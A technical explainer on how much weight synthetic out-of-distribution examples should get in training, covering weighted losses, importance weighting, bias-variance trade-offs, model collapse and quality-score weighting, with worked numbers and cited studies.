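# Reweighting synthetic out-of-distribution examples in training: benefits and risks

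## What it means to weight synthetic out-of-distribution examples

A synthetic example is a training example produced by a transformation, a simulator or a generative model rather than collected from the world. Developers often add synthetic examples that deliberately differ from the real data, to cover inputs the model will face later but the real data lack, such as photographs taken in fog or inputs an attacker has tampered with. An example is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the real data for the intended task, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Reweighting means changing how much the synthetic OOD examples count in training relative to the real ones. Weighting them heavily may improve the model's robustness, which means its performance on a stated set of shifted, corrupted or adversarial inputs, but it may also worsen performance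 on ID inputs.

### The weighted loss

Training makes an average small. For each training example a loss function returns a number, large when the model's output is far from the right answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to bring down the mean of those numbers over all N examples:

average loss = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N

Training a model to minimise its mean loss over the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the usual justification, which is that if the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, their mean loss is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss over that distribution. This argument applies only to the distribution the examples came from.

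A sample weight is a number that multiplies one example's loss:

weighted loss = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + w_Nℓ_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

Dividing each weight by the total gives positive numbers that add up to one, so they can serve as probabilities. The weighted loss is then the expected loss on an example picked at random with those probabilities. An example with weight 3 has the same effect on this average as three copies with weight 1, so changing the weights has the same effect on the objective as changing the data. The training distribution is the mix of examples a model effectively learns from, given both sampling frequency and weights.

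Take 1,000 real photographs at weight 1 and 9,000 synthetic ones at weight 0.1. The synthetic photographs hold 900 of the 1,900 units of weight, about 47%. This fraction is the synthetic share, s: the part of the total loss weight that falls on synthetic or OOD examples. With n real examples at weight 1 and m synthetic ones at weight w,

s = mw / (n + mw)

In this example, a weight of 0.1 still gives generated images almost half of the total weight in the objective. Their share, s, would be 90% with no weighting, and reducing it to 10% would require a weight of about 0.012. This share counts only weight. An example that the model already fits well has a small loss and barely changes the parameters, whatever its weight.

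### Three levers on the share

A developer can change the loss weight, the sampling frequency or the number of generated examples.

Sampling frequency matters because training algorithms rarely compute the full average. They draw a small random batch, compute the gradient (the direction in which to move the parameters), take a step and draw again. One can therefore leave every weight at 1 and instead fill 47% of each batch with synthetic photographs. Averaged over many batches, this gives the same gradient as the weights did, but the two methods differ in how far a single step strays from that average.

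An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, consider a population that is 40% group A and 60% group B, and a data set that is 90% A and 10% B. To restore the population's proportions by weighting, each example from B needs a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each example from A about 0.44. If each training step uses one example, most steps use group A, and about one in ten uses group B with its gradient multiplied by six. In the variance of the gradient, B's squared gradient is multiplied by 0.6²/0.1 = 3.6 under weighting, but by only 0.6 under resampling.

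They tried weighting and resampling on a toy problem with one parameter and two minima, the better at 1 and the worse at −1. At a learning rate (step size) of 0.5, a weighted run that began at 1.1 could end up at −1 after a few steps, while a resampled run that began at 2.0 stayed close to 1. According to their stability conditions, for these proportions, weighting keeps the better minimum stable only at learning rates up to about 0.33, while resampling keeps it stable up to 2. They designed the toy problem to be extreme, but resampling also did better in experiments in classification, regression and reinforcement learning.

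The photograph example has the same problem. A batch of 100 drawn uniformly from the 10,000 photographs contains about ten real ones, and those ten carry 53% of the weight. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data*, had this problem when OOD samples far outnumbered samples from the target task. They set the share of target samples in each batch separately from the loss weight, and test error fell when that share was either half or three-quarters.

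The number of generated examples is the lever most easily confused with the other two. If all weights are equal, every extra synthetic example raises s, but a developer can also keep s fixed as the pool grows. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) did this in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 for training. With a pool of one million generated images, each pass of 50,000 images used 15,000 real and 35,000 generated ones, so s was 0.7. For larger pools, they set s at 0.8. Increasing the pool from 5 million to 50 million generated images therefore left s unchanged and only lengthened the time before a generated image was reused, from about 125 passes to about 1,250.

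*Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2024) separates the two effects exactly in a simple case, estimating a mean. ("Surrogate" is the paper's term for cheaper data from another source, synthetic or not.) If the surrogate share s is fixed, adding surrogate examples reduces the random error that comes from having few of them. Only a smaller s reduces the error that comes from their being centred on the wrong value. The best s therefore depends on how far apart the two distributions are and on how much data there is of each.

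### Types of shift

"A different distribution" can mean several things, and weights help with some of them more than others. Here, x is an input and y is its correct label.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule connecting them to labels stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on clear photographs of animals might be used on foggy ones, where a dog should still be labeled a dog. Label shift, which Kimura and Hino call target shift, changes how common each label is but not what the inputs with that label look like. A screening model might be trained on scans of which half show a disease and then used in a clinic where one in a hundred does. Concept shift changes the rule itself. If a clinic lowers its threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, a reading of 135 is now labeled high.

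A bad generator also produces concept shift by accident. If a developer asks an image model for a wolf, gets a husky and labels it "wolf", a model trained on that example learns a false rule. Lowering the example's weight reduces its influence on training but doesn't correct the label.

### The importance weight and where it fails

The standard weight for covariate shift is the importance weight, which is an example's probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the distribution it came from. Suppose night-time photographs make up 1% of the training data and 50% of what the model will meet in use. Each night photograph gets a weight of 0.50/0.01 = 50, and each daytime photograph gets 0.50/0.99, or about 0.51. Night photographs then make up half the total weight, matching their share in use, and the weighted loss equals, in expectation, the loss in use. Kimura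 and Hino give a short general proof, in which the training probability in the weight's denominator cancels against the frequency with which examples appear in the training data.

They also report that the raw weights are unstable in numerical experiments. This happens because a few examples carry much of the weight. Among 1,000 photographs, ten would hold half of it. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally precise average. A common formula for it, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives about 40 here. *Mandoline* (2021), a work on evaluating models under distribution shift, describes a similar experiment in which the two distributions barely overlap and the few examples in the overlap receive enormous weights.

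If the share of night photographs in the training data falls from 1% to zero, the formula requires dividing by zero, and there is no example to apply the weight to. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, analyze this case using the support of a distribution, the set of examples with non-zero probability. If the training support covers the test support, importance weighting recovers the true loss. If part of the test support lies outside the training support, the weighted loss is smaller than the true loss for every possible model, because the missing region contributes nothing to it.

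One illustration is a square divided into four smaller squares, with training examples only in the two on the left and test examples in all four. Despite this gap, importance weighting did well in one version of the task, but it failed completely in another. The model still has to make predictions in the squares on the right, and whether they are correct depends on whether the rule it learned on the left happens to hold there too.

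Reweighting can't fix this, so someone has to add examples to the empty region. Fang and colleagues use a small validation set drawn from the test distribution. Where no such examples exist, a developer can generate them. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026), a review, describes generation as choosing a sampling distribution, which can deliberately differ from that of the real data. For instance, one can ask a generator only for patients with a rare adverse event. The review warns that analysts who then treat the generated records as real can get biased results.

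A generator fitted only to the real data contains no more information about the empty region than those data do. Any additional information has to come from elsewhere, such as the physics in a simulator, the rule that adding fog to a picture of a dog does not change its label, or other data used to train the generator. The weight on a synthetic OOD example is therefore partly a judgement about how far to trust that outside information. Since nobody can compute the exact importance weight of such an example, developers fix s by hand, tune it on held-out real data, or have an algorithm set it.

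### Kinds of synthetic OOD example

The loss that the weight multiplies depends on the kind of example. The most familiar kind is an input that keeps a valid label, such as a rotated or blurred photograph of a dog, or one with small changes chosen to fool the classifier. The correct label is still "dog", so the weight multiplies the ordinary classification loss.

Outliers have no right answer among the model's classes. For *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026), the researchers asked ChatGPT for objects that are unusual in a street and had the image generator Stable Diffusion paint them into real street scenes, either over a known object or on a free stretch of road. Training on outliers needs a loss of its own. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used one that is lowest when the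 classifier spreads its confidence evenly over all classes. (Their own outliers were mostly real images and text from other collections.)

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and collecting reward, a synthetic example is a whole situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse that gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes to the corner gets nearly as much reward in training as one that goes to the cheese. The two behave differently only in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and the weight on those mazes is how often training includes them.

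Text used to train a language model needs no separate labels, because the model learns by predicting each next word in the document. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of generated documents about the behaviour of AI systems to 500 billion tokens of web text, so the generated documents made up about 1% of the total.

The notation for the mix differs across these literatures, and the same symbol can have opposite meanings. In *Realistic galaxy images and improved robustness in machine learning tasks* (2022), a mixing factor α of 0.8 means that 80% of the training images are generated. In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), α is the chance of drawing a real image, so 0.8 means that 20% are generated. The "original-to-generated ratio" of Wang and colleagues can also be misread. A ratio of 0.3 means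 that 30% of the images in each pass are real, so s is 70%, not the 77% that three real images for every ten generated ones would give.

| Source | Its own number | s |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | α, weight on surrogate data | α |
| De Silva and colleagues | α, weight on target data | 1 − α |
| *Realistic galaxy images and improved robustness in machine learning tasks* | α, generated fraction | α |
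| *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* | α, chance of drawing a real image | 1 − α |
| Wang and colleagues | r, real fraction of each pass | 1 − r |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | λ, multiplier on the outlier loss: 0.5 for images, 1.0 for text | λ/(1 + λ): 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | α, probability of a maze that separates the two goals | α |
| Tice and colleagues | 5 billion tokens added to 500 billion | about 1% |

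### Different from what?

Whether a dataset is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on what the model was trained on, so a dataset can stop being OOD as training data changes. ImageNet-C, a long-standing robustness test, consists of photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, which were new to models trained on the clean ImageNet collection. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that image collections scraped from the web already contain such damage, so ImageNet-C is no longer OOD for models trained on them. They built a new test set with stranger distortions, such as photographs reassembled as mosaics of other pictures. By a standard measure of distance between sets of image features, the web-scraped collection LAION is about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from the new set.

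The mouse example also shows that a situation can be rare in training but common in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are mainly interested in the case where the mazes that reveal which goal the mouse has learned have a probability near zero in training and near one in deployment.

### Measuring accuracy and robustness

ID accuracy is the fraction of correct answers on held-out examples from the same distribution as the real data; papers on images often call it clean accuracy. Robustness has to be reported for a specific test. Wang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, when the attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. A model with the same architecture reached 95.54% and 84.86% when the limit was instead on the overall size of the change. "Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10"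 could refer to either AutoAttack figure unless the report names the attack and its limit.

Other kinds of example need other measures. Outliers have no correct class, so Hendrycks and colleagues measure how well a model detects them. One of their measures is the probability that an outlier gets a higher anomaly score than an ordinary input, where 50% is no better than guessing. Another is the false alarm rate on ordinary inputs at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. For the mouse, the measure is reward in mazes where the two goals diverge. For a language model, it can be how often the model picks a harmful option in a set of test questions.

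A study should report both ID performance and robustness because changing s can move them in opposite directions, and because some robustness scores are calculated relative to ID accuracy. *Leaving Reality to Imagination* (2023) held the training set at 1.3 million images and varied the fraction that was generated. Average accuracy on four test sets with natural shifts rose at first, then dropped by 15% as the fraction went from 0.75 to 1. Effective robustness rose throughout, so choosing the fraction by that score alone would mean removing all the real images. Effective robustness measures how far a model's accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its ID accuracy would predict, so it can rise even when both accuracies fall.

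## Why a small share of shifted data can help and a large share can hurt

A rise and fall like the one in *Leaving Reality to Imagination* appears even in estimating a single mean, where we can calculate every part of it.

Suppose a developer wants the mean of some quantity and has n real measurements with standard deviation σ. The developer also has m cheaper measurements with the same spread, but their mean is off by Δ. The estimate is a blend: 1 − s times the average of the real measurements plus s times the average of the shifted ones. Its expected squared error is

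error = (1 − s)²σ²/n + s²(σ²/m + Δ²)

The terms with σ² are variance (random error), and Δ² is squared bias (systematic error). Jain and colleagues separated these two kinds of error. Adding shifted measurements reduces the variance but not the bias.

With n = 100 real measurements, m = 1,000 shifted ones, noise σ = 10 and shift Δ = 1.6, the real measurements alone give an error of 1.00. Pooling all 1,100 at equal weight gives the shifted data a share s = 0.91 of the total weight and raises the error to 2.21. The error is lowest, at 0.73, when s = 0.27, which gives each shifted measurement about 4% of the weight of a real one.

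The first small share helps because the two costs grow at different rates. Moving s from 0 to 0.01 cuts the real data's variance term by about 0.02 and adds less than 0.0003 from the shifted data, since that part grows with s². Setting the slope to zero gives the best share:

s* = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + σ²/m + Δ²)

More real data or a larger shift lowers s*. More shifted data raises it, up to a limit. In this example, an unlimited supply of shifted data would give an s* of 0.28 and an error of 0.72, hardly better than with 1,000 shifted examples. Any share above about 0.55 is worse than using no shifted data.

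Ignoring the bias can lead to a very different weight. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, gives an example in which the estimate from a real survey is unbiased with variance 0.0025, while the estimate from a language model's simulated answers has variance 0.0001 but a bias of 0.10. Weighting by variance alone would give the simulated answers 96% of the weight, compared with 20% under the formula above.

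### The best share for real and for shifted inputs

The analysis so far assumes that the developer wants to estimate the real data's mean. Someone who adds shifted data for robustness may want to estimate the shifted mean instead, and then the real measurements are the biased ones. The table gives the squared error in estimating each mean, using the same numbers as before.

| s | Error if the real mean is the target | Error if the shifted mean is the target |
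|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.56 |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.90 |
| 0.62 | 1.17 | 0.55 |
| 0.91 | 2.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.97 | 2.50 | 0.10 |

The real mean is best when the share of shifted data, s, is 0.27, and the shifted mean is best when s is 0.97. Raising s up to 0.27 improves both means. Between 0.27 and 0.97, raising s improves the shifted mean but worsens the real one. A developer who cares equally about both should choose 0.62.

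A model with many parameters estimates many quantities at once, and the shifted data may be informative about some and misleading about others. *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection* (2026) expresses the value of a synthetic set as the information it adds minus separate penalties for random label noise and systematic label error. The best amount of synthetic information along any one direction of the input space can be zero, positive but finite, or unlimited.

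Δ stands for the error that shifted data introduce into the fitted rule, which can be small even when the inputs look quite different. For linear models, *High-Dimensional Analysis of Synthetic Data Selection* proves that a change in the inputs' covariance (how widely they spread and how they vary together) affects the error on the target distribution, while a change in their mean does not.

### The same curve in classifiers

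De Silva and colleagues found that a classifier's error on the target data can fall and then rise as OOD samples are added. In their first example, each input is a single number. The two target classes centre on −5 and 5, both with standard deviation σ = 10, and the OOD data contain the same classes shifted up by Δ = 1.6. The classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant, puts its threshold halfway between the two class averages, so the right threshold for the target data is 0. If it trains on n target and m OOD samples at equal weight, the threshold has a bias of mΔ/(n + m) and a variance of σ²/(n + m), the same as the pooled mean.

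With 100 target samples, error on the target distribution was lowest at 28 OOD samples (s = 0.22) and rose as more were added. When Δ was small enough, adding OOD samples only reduced the error. The effect in this example is tiny. The formula gives a target error of 30.94% with no OOD samples, 30.93% with 28 and 31.05% with 1,000. Even a perfectly placed threshold would misclassify 30.85%, because the classes overlap so much. The example proves that the reversal can happen, but judging whether it matters requires looking at larger models.

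Those tests used small neural networks trained on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In one, the target task was to tell upright birds from upright cats, and the OOD data were bird and cat images rotated by a fixed angle. Adding more slightly rotated images steadily lowered the target error. With larger angles, the error fell at first and then rose. At 60° and 135°, a network trained with 20 rotated images for every upright one (s = 0.95) did worse than one trained with fewer rotated images. When the task was to tell frogs from horses, adding lightly blurred images kept lowering the error, while adding heavily blurred ones eventually raised it.

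The same reversal occurred with rotated handwritten digits, with sketches added to a training set of photographs, and in DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. The target sets in these three tests had only 10 to 25 real images per class.

The reversal did not always occur. When the target was CIFAR-10 and the OOD images were ImageNet pictures of the same ten categories, adding more OOD images always lowered the error, though more slowly than extra CIFAR-10 images would have. As the amount of target data grew, the dip in error became shallower or vanished, and in some cases adding OOD data only raised the error. This is expected from the formula for s*, since a large n leaves little variance for the shifted data to remove.

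All these experiments measured error on the unmodified target images, so when rotated birds "hurt", they made the networks worse at recognizing upright birds. De Silva and colleagues were not trying to improve performance on the OOD data, and their results don't show how well the same networks would have classified rotated birds.

### Removing the rise with a weight

When the network treated all the data as one set, several common remedies failed to stop the error from rising as OOD samples accumulated. With bird against cat as the target task and ship against truck as the OOD task, data augmentation and pre-training on 14,000 ImageNet birds and cats each lowered the overall error but did not prevent the rise. Tuning the other training settings on a validation set of pure target images did not prevent it either.

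Changing the weight did. De Silva and colleagues minimised 1 − s times the average target loss plus s times the average OOD loss, and searched over a grid of values for s. In the linear example, the best s made target error fall steadily as OOD samples were added, however large the shift. In the networks, the searched weight also beat both plain pooling and a fixed s of 0.5 on all three pairs of data sets they tried. The best s was close to zero but never exactly zero. With very different OOD data, the benefit over leaving them out was marginal. (Whether weights can still matter in a network that fits every training example is disputed, but here they did.)

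Fixing s at 0.5 was sometimes enough to produce a falling error curve. This happened for photographs mixed with other styles of picture, and for a CIFAR-10 pair once data augmentation was added. Much of the harm from "too much" OOD data therefore comes from letting s grow with the number of samples, as plain pooling does.

De Silva and colleagues call their method a proof of concept because it requires knowing which samples are OOD and having held-out target data on which to tune s. A developer who generated the OOD examples already knows which ones they are, but target data is harder to get. People often generate foggy photographs because they have no real ones, and tuning on clear photographs will select the share that is best for clear weather. In the table above, that would mean choosing 0.27 when the best share for fog is 0.97.

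This is why even a few real examples from the intended distribution are valuable. *Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) frames the decision as a test of whether adding a given synthetic dataset improves performance on real data. The goal is to use as few real test points as possible, since each may require a physical measurement or a human label.

### A worst-case bound and the curve it misses

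Before these experiments, the standard theory for training on two sources was a bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. In the version that De Silva and colleagues use, rewritten in terms of s, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target error ≤ e* + 4√((1 − s)²/n + s²/m) · √(V − log δ) + 2s·d

Here e* is the lowest target error that any classifier in the chosen family can reach. V grows with the flexibility of the family, and d measures how far apart the target and OOD distributions are for classifiers in that family. The middle term accounts for limited data, and the last term accounts for the shift.

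Minimising the right-hand side gives a formula for the best share. Write ρ for √(V − log δ)/d, roughly the flexibility of the family divided by the distance between the distributions. Then

s* = 0 if n ≥ 4ρ²

s* = m/(n + m) · (1 − n/√(4ρ²(n + m) − nm)) otherwise

With n = 100 and m = 1,000, doubling the distance between the distributions, which lowers ρ from 10 to 5, reduces the best share of OOD data, s*, from 0.75 to zero. The mean formula never gives exactly zero because it squares the bias, so a very small share of shifted data adds almost no error. In the bound, the penalty for the shift is proportional to s, even when s is small. The best share was never exactly zero in the network experiments, which fits the mean formula better.

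In practice ρ is hard to estimate, so De Silva and colleagues suggest tuning s on validation data instead. They also found that, in the linear example with equal weights, the bound did not follow the dip and rise in the true error.

Under equal weights, s is m/(n + m), and the square root in the middle term simplifies to √((1 − s)/n). The bound is then a constant plus a multiple of √(1 − s) plus a multiple of s. This curve bends downward everywhere, so it cannot fall and then rise, and its lowest point is at one end. But the true squared error of the pooled mean is (1 − s)σ²/n + s²Δ², which bends upward and can have its lowest point in the middle.

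The bound is also very loose. For the linear example with 100 target samples and 95% confidence, the allowance for limited data alone is about 2.2, although an error rate can't exceed 1. De Silva and colleagues found, however, that the bound's shape matched the true curve better when the shift was large.

### Synthetic data as a regulariser

Shidani, Farghly and colleagues (2026) found the same limitation in *Beyond Real Data*. With a fixed real data set and equal weights, the best choice under the classical bounds they examined is either no synthetic data or as much as possible. To get a finite answer, they changed the problem by assuming that the generator can supply unlimited examples, so the synthetic part of the loss has no sampling noise.

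Synthetic data can act as a regulariser, a term in the objective that discourages a model from fitting the noise in a small data set. Ordinary ridge regression pulls the fitted function toward zero, whereas synthetic data pull it toward the function that the generator follows, with s setting the strength of the pull. A strong pull makes the model less sensitive to any single real example, but if the generator is wrong, the model learns the same error.

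Their main bound has the form

expected error ≲ R* + s·ξ·W + (1 − s)·K·B^(2/(d + 2))

where R* is the lowest achievable error, ξ and K are constants, and d is the effective dimension of the real data. W is the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic distributions, which measures how far one would have to move the probability in one to turn it into the other. B contains terms proportional to R*/s and 1/(sN), where N is the number of real examples, plus one proportional to W. Near s = 0, B is huge because almost nothing stabilises the model. Near s = 1 the last term vanishes and the full charge for the mismatch, ξW, remains. The result is a U-shaped curve.

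If W is zero, that penalty disappears and the best s is 1, so a developer with a perfect generator should produce as much data as possible. Any mismatch between the generated data and the test distribution moves the best share below 1. Similarly, in the mean formula, s* approaches 1 only if Δ is zero and m is unlimited.

For kernel regression, a method for fitting smooth curves, the best number of synthetic examples has also been derived as a function of N, the number of real examples. At the smoothness setting used in the simulations, it grows roughly as N to the power 0.76. With ten times as much real data, the best amount of synthetic data would be just under six times as large, so its share of the total shrinks.

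The tests of this theory used brain scans and CIFAR-10. In the brain-scan test, a network learned to mark damage from multiple sclerosis on MRI scans. It trained on 100 real scans (about 4,500 image slices) and was validated on 20 more from the same source. The researchers added between 0.25 and 8 synthetic slices per real one, so the synthetic share s ranged from 0.20 to 0.89. They deliberately degraded the generator by stopping its 600-step denoising process 50, 150 or 300 steps early. In every case, validation loss fell and then rose as s increased. With noisier images, this U-shaped curve was sharper and the best synthetic share was smaller.

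With the best generator, loss was lowest at about two synthetic slices per real one (s = 0.67), close to the formula's prediction of 1.958 (s = 0.66). This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula gives the best ratio only up to a constant factor and its result depends on the units of the pixel values. After the usual rescaling to unit variance, the same calculation gives a ratio of 0.12 (s = 0.11). Shidani and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity as a limitation. The U-shape does not depend on this calculation.

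In the CIFAR-10 test, a small classifier trained on 500 real images plus synthetic images from one of three generators of different quality. With the best generator, accuracy on real validation images kept improving with more synthetic images, up to the largest number tested. With the two worse generators, the gains shrank or accuracy fell.

In both tests, the generator had learned from real images that the downstream model never saw. The MRI collection held more than 200,000 scans from two sources, and the generator trained on the rest of the scans from one of them. Part of the gain must therefore come from those extra scans, and a developer who trains a generator on only 100 scans should expect a smaller gain.

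Shidani and colleagues also studied a case where the test distribution differs from the real training data. The real training scans came from one imaging contractor and the test scans from another, whose scans the generator had trained on. In the bound for this case, the synthetic share s multiplies the distance from the test distribution to the synthetic data, and 1 − s multiplies its distance to the real training data. Clean synthetic scans improved results considerably on the second contractor's scans, but adding more real scans from the first contractor worked better than adding the noisiest synthetic ones. Their rule of thumb for both situations is one to two synthetic examples per real one (s = 0.50 to 0.67), provided the generator is good.

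A different measure of distance may be more useful for classifiers. *Provably Improving Generalization of Few-Shot Models with Synthetic Data* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Tri and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between the model's outputs on real and synthetic images. Two sets of images that look different can still be close by this measure if the model gives similar outputs for both. The paper's bound on real test error improves when this distance is small and when the model's outputs vary little within each region that contains real examples. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that synthetic images should be close to the real ones but also diverse.

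### Training on a model's own output

So far the synthetic data have come from a fixed source, but developers can also train a model on data from an earlier model, then use the new one to generate data for the next, and so on. The deterioration that can result is called model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) lists at least four phenomena that go by this name, including errors that grow without limit and outputs that shrink to one or a few types.

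A developer estimates a mean from 100 real measurements, with an error of 1.00. If the developer then discards those measurements, draws 100 synthetic ones centred on the estimate and averages them, the new sampling error adds to the old one. The expected error is 2.00 after one such round and 3.00 after two, and it keeps rising with further rounds.

Keeping the old data limits how much error synthetic data can add. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (2026) analyses a growing pool to which each round adds a new batch. If every new batch is synthetic, the error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, levelling off at π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the original data. If more than half of each new batch is real, the error shrinks toward zero in inverse proportion to the number of rounds. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* reports that in linear regression, test error grew when synthetic data replaced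 the real data and levelled off when both accumulated.

Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization*, calculated the best mix for linear models with more parameters than training examples. In each round, the model receives fresh real labels with weight 1 − s, and labels from the previous round's model with weight s. The test inputs come from the same distribution as the real training inputs. For the model that fits its training labels exactly with the smallest possible parameters, the long-run variance is the variance from real labels alone multiplied by

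((1 − s)² + s²) / (1 − s²)

The factor is lowest, at 0.62, when s is 0.38 and the weight on real labels is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. It is 0.67 at s = 0.5, returns to 1 at s = 2/3 and reaches 4.3 at s = 0.9. With only synthetic labels, the error grows without limit. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derived optimal weights for the same kind of procedure, and Garg and colleagues later extended this work to models with many parameters.

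For ridge regression, they proved that the best s never exceeds one-half in several standard settings, including when all input features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The best s is close to one-half when the real labels are very noisy. It approaches 0.38 as the ridge penalty vanishes and zero as the penalty becomes very large.

A model's own output can help in this set-up because the developer discards each round's real labels after use, and the previous model is the only remaining record of them. Its synthetic labels pass on some of that information. When Garg and colleagues reused the original real labels in every round instead of adding fresh ones, the synthetic labels contained nothing that the real ones lacked, and the factor became 1/(1 − s²), which is lowest at s = 0.

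*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a regression model in which a synthetic share as low as 1% can stop larger training sets from improving performance on the real distribution, even without repeated rounds of training on synthetic data. The mean formula has the same property, since a fixed s leaves an error of at least s²Δ² however much data one collects. With s = 0.01 and Δ = 1.6, that floor is 0.000256. It becomes as large as the sampling error of the real data only at about 390,000 real measurements, so it can be irrelevant for a project with far fewer.

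The floor also depends on holding s fixed as n grows. If s instead follows the best share in the mean formula, which falls toward zero as n grows, the floor falls with it. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proves that training first on synthetic data and then on real data alone avoids the floor that a constant mixture creates.

Evidence from language models suggests that the type of synthetic text matters more than these theories imply. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested a single round of training at large scale. Rewritten web pages mostly helped, but generated textbook-style text often hurt performance in a pattern resembling model collapse, even when most of the mixture was natural text.

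### Rebalancing for an unknown test distribution

The best share of shifted data depends on the test distribution, which a developer may not know. In *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024) consider the worst result over all test distributions that are sufficiently spread out across a known range of inputs. They prove that if a classifier can reach the same average error on any training distribution, training on a uniform distribution gives the best worst-case guarantee.

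If night photographs make up 1% of the training distribution, for example, a classifier with 5% overall error could be wrong about all of them. If they make up half, a classifier with the same overall error can be wrong about at most a tenth of them.

When the training data are not uniform, a developer can use importance weights for a uniform target, which are proportional to 1/p, where p is an example's probability density in the training data. Loukas and colleagues bound the resulting error on the uniform distribution by the sum of

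- the weighted training error
- a term for how poorly the training sample represents its own distribution, which grows with the largest weight β and with how abruptly the weights change between similar inputs
- 2β√(2 ln(1/δ)/n), an allowance for chance
- the remaining distance between the uniform distribution and the reweighted one.

Weights close to 1/p shrink the last item, which should help on OOD inputs. But they can also make β very large, which increases the second and third items and may hurt ID performance. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the allowance for chance is about 0.05 if no weight exceeds 1, and about 0.49 if the largest is 10. Loukas and colleagues therefore suggest capping or smoothing the weights, which makes the fit more stable but leaves the data less uniform.

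One experiment reweighted real examples to train a model to identify animals in wildlife camera photographs. It was scored by macro F1, which averages a measure of detection quality over species. On cameras absent from training, rebalancing raised the score from 31.0 to 31.5, and the best variant reached 35.5. On familiar cameras, the score rose from 47.0 to 48.1 with rebalancing and to 49.8 with the best variant. The gain on familiar cameras is not clear evidence of better in-distribution performance, because the "in-distribution" test photographs were not a random draw from the training distribution.

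The trade-off is clearer for coloured handwritten digits, where colour predicts the label during training and the relation reverses in one test group. The best variant raised accuracy on the reversed group from 10% to 37%, but it also used a different rule for choosing the final model, and the result varied widely between runs. On the test group where colour was most reliable, accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.5%.

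On a third task, predicting wealth from satellite images, basic rebalancing had the opposite of the intended effect. The correlation between predicted and true wealth rose from 0.82 to 0.84 for countries in the training data and fell from 0.78 to 0.75 for new ones. Many images from the new countries lay outside the range of the training data, where there were no examples to weight.

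## How the weights are set

The formulas for the best synthetic share require numbers that a developer rarely has, such as the size of the shift. They also give every synthetic example the same weight, even though some may be useful and others mislabeled. Methods that weight examples individually use a quality score, an estimated importance weight, the model's current loss on the example, or the example's effect on validation performance.

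### Quality scores

A developer can give all synthetic examples the same weight, below 1, and then raise the weights of the better ones. *Task-Conditioned Synthetic Data Generation for Improving Machine Learning Performance* (Ebrahimy, Lucas and Atzmueller, 2026) does this for tables of agricultural data. Its method, TCSDG, generates extra rows for identifying crops from satellite measurements and for predicting crop yields. For crop identification, the method has four steps.

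1. For each crop, a Bayesian network (a model of how the columns of a table depend on one another) learns from the real rows and generates at least six times as many candidates as the method needs.
2. A teacher model, the pretrained tabular model TabICL, takes the real rows as examples and estimates the probability of each crop for every candidate.
3. A candidate passes if the teacher gives its assigned crop a probability of at least 0.5 (more for some crops), if the teacher's top choice leads the next by at least 0.05, and if the teacher is about as uncertain as it is on real rows of that crop.
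4. About 60% of the synthetic rows come from candidates that pass. The rest come from the other candidates and cover the range of inputs more evenly.

Real rows have weight 1, and each synthetic row gets

w = 0.3 · (1 + α · score)

where the score runs from 0 to 1 and summarises the teacher's judgement. The developer chooses α. At α = 0 every synthetic row has weight 0.3, and at α = 1 the weights run from 0.3 to 0.6. Ebrahimy and colleagues settled on 0.3 after preliminary analyses. The extra cost is small, because TabICL needs no training of its own for each task.

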